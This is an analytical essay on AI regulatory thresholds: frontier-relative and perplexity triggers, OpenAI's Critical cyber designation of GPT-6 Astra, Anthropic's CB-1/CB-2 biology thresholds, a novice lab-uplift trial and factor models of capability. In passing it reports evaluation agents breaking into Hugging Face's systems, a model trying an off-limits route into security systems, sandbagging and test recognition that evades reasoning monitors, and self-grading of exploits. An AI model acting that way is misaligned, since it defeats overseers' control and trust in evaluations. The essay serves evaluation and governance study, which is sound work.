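
### A threshold that moves with the best models

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier systems as general-purpose ones whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art, rather than setting a fixed number. To make this a legal test, a regulator would choose a performance measure, look up the best score from a year earlier, and cover every general-purpose model that now reaches it.

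Unlike a threshold set at some fraction of the largest training run, this rule covers a developer that reaches the frontier with relatively little compute. It would have covered DeepSeek-V3, for instance, if the model did match GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

A developer planning a training run cannot be sure whether such a rule will apply, because that depends partly on what competitors do. A regulator may not know either, because the best model may be unannounced. If progress stalls for a year, last year's best score equals this year's, so only models that match the best remain covered. Those just behind drop out, although they are no safer than before.

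These defects matter less for the paper's purpose, which is to decide who should be audited. It recommends a basic level of outside assessment for frontier AI generally. For the companies closest to the state of the art, its near-term goal is a deeper level, with auditors seeing more confidential information and relying less on the company's own statements. If a model falls on the wrong side of the line, its developer undergoes an unnecessary audit or avoids a necessary one.

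### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed basing limits on AI development partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. For a test text of N tokens, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | earlier tokens))

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and Σ means adding up the results for all N tokens. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The average of the negative logarithms is about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. A model would get the same score if it split its probability equally among four tokens at every step and the correct token was always one of them. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a perplexity trigger fires when the score falls below the threshold.

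The exponent, 1.39 in this example, is the log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as the loss in Heim and Koessler's chain from compute to loss to capability to risk. A perplexity trigger is therefore based on loss directly, rather than on compute as a proxy for it. If a better algorithm lowers perplexity using the same number of operations, the compute count doesn't reflect the improvement.

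This matters to Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, because he expects AI to speed up research into training methods (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he thinks a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

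Pachocki's evidence is a series of OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on the company's main test set, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been giving its models for over a year. Pachocki expects more such capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

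The correlation is suggestive, but it comes from one company, and other things were improving at the same time. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and other work after pretraining. A trigger based on perplexity would have treated GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 as nearly equal.

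Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing perplexity, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. A limit on perplexity alone would also encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which perplexity does not measure.

He also accepts that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare, because the laboratories use different test sets and training data. Lambert points out in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that changing the token vocabulary can lower perplexity by itself. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a whole passage, with a total negative logarithm of 100. If one model divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.8. The two models predict the passage equally well, but their scores differ by as much as those of GPT-3.5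 and the models in which OpenAI saw transformative capabilities.

A partial solution is to divide by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on how a model splits it up. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested this when the company published its own score. Its MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use its test data, an arrangement Suleyman called a special case.

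Most outsiders have no such access. The test text comes from OpenAI's internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), and Infocom reports that third parties cannot verify the figures. A regulator could build its own secret test set, but the results would depend on the text it chose. A model trained mainly on biology might predict software code badly and so not trigger a limit based on code.

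Pachocki also cautions that nobody knows how low log-perplexity can go, which makes it hard to choose a threshold. The floor is above zero because some of any text is unpredictable. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only about a sixth if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so a threshold set slightly too low could allow a lot of extra capability.

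OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on November 30, included the idea in a wider call to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The thresholds would be defined using perplexity alongside other evaluations, and the first would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

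This proposal would use a general-capability trigger to stop development until safeguards catch up, which is one of the most demanding uses for such a trigger. Perplexity is suitable in one respect, because a developer can measure it during pretraining and halt the run. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date, and Infocom adds that the later post doesn't settle how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would have. According to thezvi, Anthropic has said that it prefers capability evaluations, though he criticises the company for not naming a concrete alternative metric.

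## Thresholds for specific dangerous capabilities

A domain-specific trigger is derived from a particular harm and defined by something a developer can test. General measures, such as a compute total or a perplexity score, don't indicate which harm to prepare for.

### From threat model to safeguard

Setting a threshold for a dangerous capability begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause a harm, how they would do it, and what currently stops them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions that a capability must meet before the company tracks it closely. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible path to the harm. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also have been impossible to cause with the tools of about 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to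 remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI currently qualify. For now, OpenAI studies nuclear risks without tracking them closely, partly because much of the relevant information is classified.

One cyber threat model involves a small group that wants to sabotage industrial or military systems. The owners have patched every flaw they know about, so the group needs flaws that nobody has reported, and few people can find those. An AI model that finds and exploits such flaws without an expert's help would make the plan feasible.

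A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working code to exploit them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

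Evaluators can't let a model attack a real power station, so they test its ability to carry out cyberattacks on substitutes, such as copies of real software running on isolated computers. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its policy covers. In doubtful cases it conducts "deep dives", which include attacks led by human experts and studies in real laboratories.

The automated tests need a pass mark, which OpenAI sets in advance and calls an indicative threshold. A small test may not show whether a model is above the mark. If a model breaks into 12 of 20 programs, it scores 60%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 39% to 78%, so the true rate could be above or below a pass mark of 50%. Partly for this reason, OpenAI doesn't decide on the score alone. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation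 to senior management.

The last step attaches a safeguard to the threshold. OpenAI's lower level, High, requires protections against misuse before release. Critical also requires protections during development, because someone could steal an unreleased model and the model could attack other systems during training. The 2025 policy requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

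### The designation of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first applied the Critical level to GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship model. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all uses in which the model could take actions, including training and testing.

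On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the threshold.

The published evidence is stronger when it comes from tests other than standard benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws, but descriptions of those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra took control of the software much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. During the test, it also discovered and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws), which it could hardly have memorised.

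Human experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. It also found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of the operating system.

These results show that Astra can build zero-day exploits against well-defended software. They are weaker evidence that it can do so for "many" critical systems, since OpenAI describes expert-led attacks on only two targets. The announcement also restates the threshold's "without human intervention" as "without a person guiding each step", which is slightly looser. OpenAI therefore had to judge whether Astra met the threshold, and it resolved the doubt in favour of stricter safeguards.

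Those safeguards address both malicious users and the model's own conduct. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but refusals alone are not enough. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses software to screen for abuse, applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky, and initially limits advanced cyber work to a small group of testers.

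To test Astra's own behavior, OpenAI gave it very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting route into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried that route in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed this test after agents running one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident.

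After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused only some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large reinforcement-learning run on August 28, four days before the designation. Whether this satisfied the 2025 policy depends on when OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, which OpenAI itself judges.

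Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards on Astra may interrupt legitimate users' harmless tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. For customers who use Astra through their own software, a flagged task stops.

### Ruling in and ruling out

OpenAI's August 7 and September 1 statements need different kinds of proof. To show that a model has a capability, or "rule it in", an evaluator needs a convincing demonstration, such as a working exploit. Ruling it out requires showing that nobody could elicit the capability, even with more time or better tools or methods than the evaluator had.

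Repeated failure gives surprisingly weak evidence of absence. If a model fails n independent attempts at a task, the highest success rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all n independent attempts at a dangerous task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. After 20 failures, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, and after 300 it could be as high as 1%. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who also made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Applying this bound to attackers also assumes that they are no better than the evaluator at using the model.

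Evaluators can sometimes rule out a capability by testing something easier that it depends on. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses is unlikely to guide a beginner through making one. But a model that passes the easier test may or may not be able to guide a beginner. Many current models are in this position, which is what developers mean when they say they "cannot rule out" a capability.

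Developers add safeguards even when they are unsure whether a model has a dangerous capability, because leaving out needed safeguards could do far more harm than adding unneeded ones. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, L the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and C the cost of the safeguards. Adding them is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C. With invented figures of $5 billion for L and $50 million for C, safeguards are worthwhile if p is above 1%. Safeguards also take time to build, so OpenAI plans to start on them when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding.

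Safeguards added as a precaution are hard to remove. A developer that adds them because it can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability would need that proof to remove them.

### Biology: CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two capability thresholds the company uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the job of the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

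Anthropic reached a different conclusion at each level for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), the model is about as capable as earlier models that the company had "conservatively treated" as able to help with known weapons, so Anthropic treats it as CB-1 too. It has matching safeguards, including software that screens conversations as they happen and blocks dangerous help.

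This reasoning goes back at least to 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model gave significant help with such weapons (*System card*, 2025). More than a year later, Anthropic still finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1. It now routinely applies CB-1 safeguards across a whole family of models, even to Claude Haiku 5.5, its small and fast model.

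For CB-2, Anthropic relied heavily on experts who probed Opus 5.5 for dangerous help. They found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on abstracts, and made errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce experts. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports expert ratings of Mythos 5.1, a similar model. Most experts thought it could do the majority of steps but left narrow gaps, some considered it a knowledgeable specialist, and none called it a world-leading expert.

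Anthropic handles uncertainty differently at CB-2 than at CB-1. If it is unsure whether a model has crossed the CB-1 threshold, it treats the model as having crossed. It judges that Opus 5.5 has not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but still adds wider safeguards that restrict some legitimate biology research. It does not apply these safeguards to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is well behind Opus 5.5 in this area.

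A model below the CB-2 threshold can still be dangerous. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, though this was less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic had earlier defined CB-2 in terms of helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, then changed this to replacing world-leading specialists and called the change a clarification. Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5 was below the threshold might have been harder to defend under the older wording.

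### What happened when novices went into the laboratory

All these judgements depend on the assumption that a model's performance on tests is related to what people can achieve with its help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this assumption with a randomised trial. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to complete tasks resembling the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

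The researchers gave 77 participants access to the internet and to leading models, without the usual safety filters, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without instruction in a fully equipped laboratory and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a stand-in virus.

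| Completed all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The AI group had a slightly lower success rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though everyone had expected AI to at least double the rate. Yet leading models were already outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting.

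Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Much laboratory skill is also physical, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

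The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and AI users got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

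Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing all three tasks. Its results make a tenfold improvement very implausible but cannot rule out a twofold one. Claude Opus 4 was among the available models, so the trial does little to resolve Anthropic's 2025 doubt about that model.

The trial is also out of date, because today's models are much stronger and novices may now be better at using them. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. The trial still shows that a model can score high on a benchmark but give little practical help, so a regulator shouldn't treat the score as a measure of uplift, meaning how much the model improves a person's chance of success.

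### How evaluations go wrong

A threshold can fail even when its threat model is right, because the test may measure the AI model's capabilities inaccurately. One cause is weak elicitation, or failing to get the model's best performance. OpenAI tries to prevent this by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the strongest settings and the best available supporting software. It treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better elicitation method.

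Test results also depend on how much computing the model is allowed to use. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines a test in which Mythos 5.1 had to model and design RNA sequences. Anthropic let the model use a million tokens, worth about $50 at the public price of Fable 5.1, while human participants had two to three hours. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They suggest reporting scores at increasing budgets to show whether the model had reached its limit. The novice trial had a different limitation because it measured what beginners could get from the models rather than what the models could do, so the two results are useful for assessing different attackers.

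A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic found that this model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so, which means that reading its written reasoning would not be enough to catch sandbagging. Anthropic so also examined the model's internal computations, though it described these methods as experimental. If OpenAI finds sandbagging that it can't overcome, its policy is to assume a cautiously high estimate of the model's real ability. A model that recognises tests can also look better behaved than it is. Astra's perfect record with the tempting security systems would be less reassuring if Astra had recognised them as bait.

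Saturation is a more routine problem, and it affects general benchmarks too. A saturated test can't distinguish a model that has just become dangerous from one far beyond that point. Anthropic had this problem when a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the dangerous range on a test of online influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets instead of people. Developers usually respond to saturation with a harder test, as OpenAI did with its newer set of browser flaws, but they don't always keep up. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026.

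When models saturate evaluations, developers depend more on human judgement. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model saturated many evaluations and that Anthropic's revised policy gives less weight to yes-or-no thresholds and more to overall assessments of risk. This change is a reasonable response to bad tests, but it makes the trigger less predictable and harder for outsiders to check.

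Results can also come too late. OpenAI's staff were already working with Astra when the company realised it might be Critical, and the testing itself caused the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation. Developers can test unfinished versions during training and set up strong containment before they know the result. After its August finding, OpenAI also planned to recommend security controls to outside organisations that run its riskier tests.

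Developers mostly test themselves, and this is the hardest problem to fix. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house. Anthropic reports that in one cyber test, the model under test also graded whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI each write their own thresholds, choose the tests, interpret the results and lose money if a result delays a release.

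Outside testing would help, but so far it is uneven. METR tested Mythos 5.1's ability to automate AI research and agreed with Anthropic's assessment. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found no sign of a similar check on biology, where the evidence depends on perhaps fewer than ten experts, including three for chemical weapons. The review agrees that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2, but calls for an outside assessor to see the private data and publish a conclusion, so that the public doesn't have to rely only on the company's word.

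### A lower compute threshold for biology

Regulators can avoid some of these problems by limiting a trigger to one field and basing it on a quantity that developers know before training, such as the amount of computation. The revoked US Executive Order 14110 took this approach. Its reporting threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold.

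The lower threshold makes sense because specialised models need much less computation. Training a hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of DNA would take about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, which is above the biological threshold but only about an eight-hundredth of the general one. At the chip prices that Heim and Koessler assume, a run of 10^23 operations costs about $70,000, so the rule could apply to university laboratories as well as large companies, though it only requires them to report.

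The biological threshold still used the type of training data as a proxy for dangerous capability. A large model trained on harmless plant genes could exceed it, while a smaller model trained on dangerous viruses could stay below it. Because the threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, a developer could also avoid it by adding enough ordinary text to make those sequences a minority of the data.

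The lower threshold covered only one route to a biological weapon. A specialised sequence model might help an expert design a new pathogen, which is close to the concern behind CB-2. The chatbots in the novice trial are general language models trained mostly on text, so the 10^26 threshold would have applied to them, however well they could explain laboratory work.

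## What each trigger catches when capability has several dimensions

If a model's abilities in biology and hacking always rose and fell with its other abilities, the law would need only a single general trigger. The weaker that correlation is, the stronger the case for separate thresholds in those areas.

### Specialists and all-rounders

To compare the two kinds of trigger, write a model's capability as a list of scores, c = (c₁, c₂, ..., cₙ), with one score from 0 to 100 for each field. A general-capability trigger fires when a weighted sum of the scores reaches a line T:

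w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + ... + wₙcₙ ≥ T

If the weights are equal and add up to one, this sum is the mean. A set of domain-specific triggers fires when any single score reaches the line for its own field:

c₁ ≥ t₁, or c₂ ≥ t₂, ..., or cₙ ≥ tₙ

This example scores three hypothetical models on biology, hacking, planning and persuasion. The general trigger is set at a mean score of 60, and each domain trigger is set at 80. Each model gives a different result.

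| Model | Scores | Mean | General trigger | Domain triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 85, 30, 30, 30 | 43.75 | Silent | Biology fires |
| All-rounder | 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70 | Fires | Silent |
| Strong in everything | 85, 75, 70, 65 | 73.75 | Fires | Biology fires |

The specialist falls well below the general trigger. Even if its other three scores rose to 51 each, its mean would still be below 60. A longer list of fields makes the problem worse, because a score of 85 adds about 21 points to a mean over four fields but only 8.5 to a mean over ten. A regulator who adds benchmarks in harmless subjects to make a general score more representative therefore also makes it less sensitive to capability in dangerous ones.

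Changing the weights helps only with a danger the regulator already has in mind. If biology gets 70% of the weight and the other fields 10% each, the specialist scores 68.5 and the trigger fires. A model with the same profile, but with its 85 in hacking instead of biology, scores 35.5 and the trigger doesn't fire.

With only two fields, the difference can be drawn on a square, with biology scores on one axis and hacking scores on the other. The general trigger is a diagonal line across the square, and the two domain triggers are lines that meet at a right angle at (80, 80). The triangle between the diagonal and that point contains the all-rounders that only the general trigger catches. The specialists that only a domain trigger catches are near the two corners of the square where one score is very high and the other is low.

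Missing the all-rounder matters if a harm needs several skills together. Suppose an attack has four stages, one for each field, and each score is the percentage chance of getting through that stage. The all-rounder completes the attack 24% of the time (0.7⁴) and the specialist 2.3% of the time. The domain triggers would catch the specialist but miss the all-rounder, which is about ten times as likely to succeed.

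The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen something similar within a single field, cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on short tests of separate hacking skills. AISI also ran both models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where an attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence. V4-Pro got less far on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was not at the cyber frontier. A threshold based on the short tests would have treated V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 as equally dangerous. AISI cannot tell whether a model stalls on the network because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan, and it gives the network results less weight because it has few such simulations.

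One remedy is to test whole attacks, so that the domain score includes planning and persistence. Another is a joint trigger that fires when a model scores above a lower threshold on every skill an attack needs. With that threshold at 65, the trigger would catch the all-rounder and the model that is strong in everything, but not the specialist. Unlike a general trigger, both remedies require someone to have thought of the combination of skills and built a test for it.

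### The one-factor model

How often specialists occur is an empirical matter, and psychologists have a simple model for it, which they developed to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *AI Cartography* (2026) applies it to AI benchmarks:

score = loading × general factor + specific part

The general factor, g, is a single number for each model that affects its score in every field. The loading is how strongly scores in one field depend on g. The specific part is whatever g does not explain, such as the effect of unusual training data, together with measurement error. If every quantity has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, the model becomes:

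c = λg + √(1 − λ²) × s

Here λ is the loading and s is the specific part. The general factor accounts for λ² of the variation between models in that field, and the specific part accounts for the rest. At a loading of 0.8, the general factor accounts for 64% and the specific part for 36%.

We can use the model to calculate how many dangerous AI models a general trigger misses. Suppose that g and s are both normally distributed, that the top 10% of AI models in some field are dangerous, and that the trigger fires for the 29% of AI models with the highest g.

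| Loading | Share of variation from the specific part | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 28% |
| 0.4 | 84% | 44% |
| 0 | 100% | 71% |

In the bottom row, the trigger does no better than picking 29% of models at random. *AI Cartography* describes this extreme as the naive assumption behind many leaderboards, that each benchmark measures an ability unrelated to the rest.

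These figures overstate how well real triggers work, because they assume that the trigger measures g exactly. Training compute is only a proxy for g. If compute correlated with g at 0.75, and its errors were unrelated to the specific part, a loading of 0.8 would in effect fall to 0.6 (0.8 × 0.75), and the share of dangerous models missed would rise from 10% to 28%.

### How closely dangerous capabilities follow general ones

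*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on 10 standard benchmarks and found that one general factor explained 75% of the variation, with every loading above 0.76. If dangerous capabilities tracked the general factor as closely as these benchmarks do, the trigger in the table would miss at most about 14% of dangerous models.

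Other analyses leave more room for specialised models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one general component captured about half of the variation in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. A second, much smaller component separated models good at acting on a computer from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models were at one end, hence the name. Earlier studies differ on the number of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three, interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) attributed 65.6% of the variation to a general factor, though a statistical model with only that factor fitted the data poorly.

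Epoch AI puts the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks at 0.73, but warns that benchmarks correlate more strongly when they cover models with a wide range of release dates. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test. Such figures therefore probably overstate how well a general trigger would sort the models of any one year. A regulator has to tell this year's models apart, and their general scores are much closer together, so domain-specific capability has more influence on which of them is dangerous.

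How far a general trigger can be relied on depends on why benchmark scores correlate, as well as how strongly. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance everywhere, with a "contingent" one, in which developers improve many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. In a deep world, a general trigger would work even for a danger that no one had thought to test, but in a contingent world the correlation depends on developers' habits and offers no protection against someone who deliberately builds a specialised model. Epoch AI treats the second component as weak evidence for the contingent view, and thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence.

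Few studies measure dangerous capabilities directly. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that models' scores on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, closely tracked both general capability and training compute in all three fields. That supports general triggers, but the benchmark tests only knowledge, and the trial with laboratory novices showed that a model's knowledge may translate into little practical help.

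General capability barely predicts a model's willingness to do harm. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' ratings on a popular leaderboard with how safely they behaved in scenarios about biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and self-proliferation, and found a correlation of only about 0.10. A trigger meant to find models that will misbehave would therefore need to measure their conduct.

The choice of general test also affects the result. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports general and cyber scores for the same models. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download.

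| Model | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | ExploitBench (writing exploits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 92.9 | 80.1 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5 | 78.0 | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.9 | 60.7 | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.4 | 41.7 | 21.4 |

GLM-5.2 scores almost the same as Mythos Preview on the science questions, so a general trigger based on that test could not separate them. PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs, ranks the four models in the same order as the exploit test. Four models are too few to establish a correlation, and rewriting programs is a skill close to hacking. Still, general benchmarks that are too easy may explain part of what looks like a specific cyber ability. When CAISI combined all its tests, the gap between general and cyber results mostly closed. GLM-5.2's overall capability resembled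 that of a model from December 2025, and its cyber capability resembled that of a model from February 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Kimi K3

The best-documented case of a dangerous capability arising from general progress is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group of companies and software developers in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit software flaws. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and say that the improvements that make a model better at patching flaws also make it better at exploiting them.

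The ability to write exploits rose abruptly between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 several hundred attempts to turn known flaws in Firefox into working exploits, and it succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment. On another test, with about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Opus 4.6 never got beyond the third of five severity levels, while Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched targets.

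Steady general progress can produce a jump like this if a task has many steps. Suppose an exploit needs ten steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes the exploit 0.6% of the time, and one that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it 35% of the time. Raising the success rate on each step by half therefore raises the success rate for the whole exploit nearly sixtyfold.

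Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account of the cause against the training data, but the size of the jump has some outside support. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The comparison is with earlier cyber scores, so it does not show whether Mythos Preview's hacking ability also improved more than its general ability.

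Epoch AI found Mythos Preview's advance much clearer in writing exploits than in discovering flaws, which earlier models already did well. In the heavily checked code of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Even cyber capability therefore has more than one dimension, and a trigger based on discovering flaws alone might have shown little change.

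Mythos Preview is good evidence for general triggers, because a trigger based on overall capability could have caught a danger that Anthropic says nobody set out to create. But a general score would not have shown which field had become dangerous, or that the change would come with this model rather than the next, both of which Anthropic learned from cyber tests.

By contrast, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has strong general benchmark scores but much weaker cyber scores, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a joint preliminary evaluation, the British and American institutes tested it on the 41 flaws in ExploitBench (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code, while the most cyber-capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws. On "The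 Last Ones", it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

A general trigger set to find the models with the most dangerous hacking abilities might therefore catch Kimi K3 by mistake, although Kimi K3 is not harmless. It completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and UK AISI / CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it initial access.

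The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the uneven profile. A US government adviser has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain plenty of general coding and little about exploits. This explanation is unproven, but if it is right, a developer can copy much of a model's general ability without copying its ability in one field, as would be possible in Epoch AI's contingent world. A developer could presumably also use distillation to favour a dangerous field over the rest.

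### Screening first and testing second

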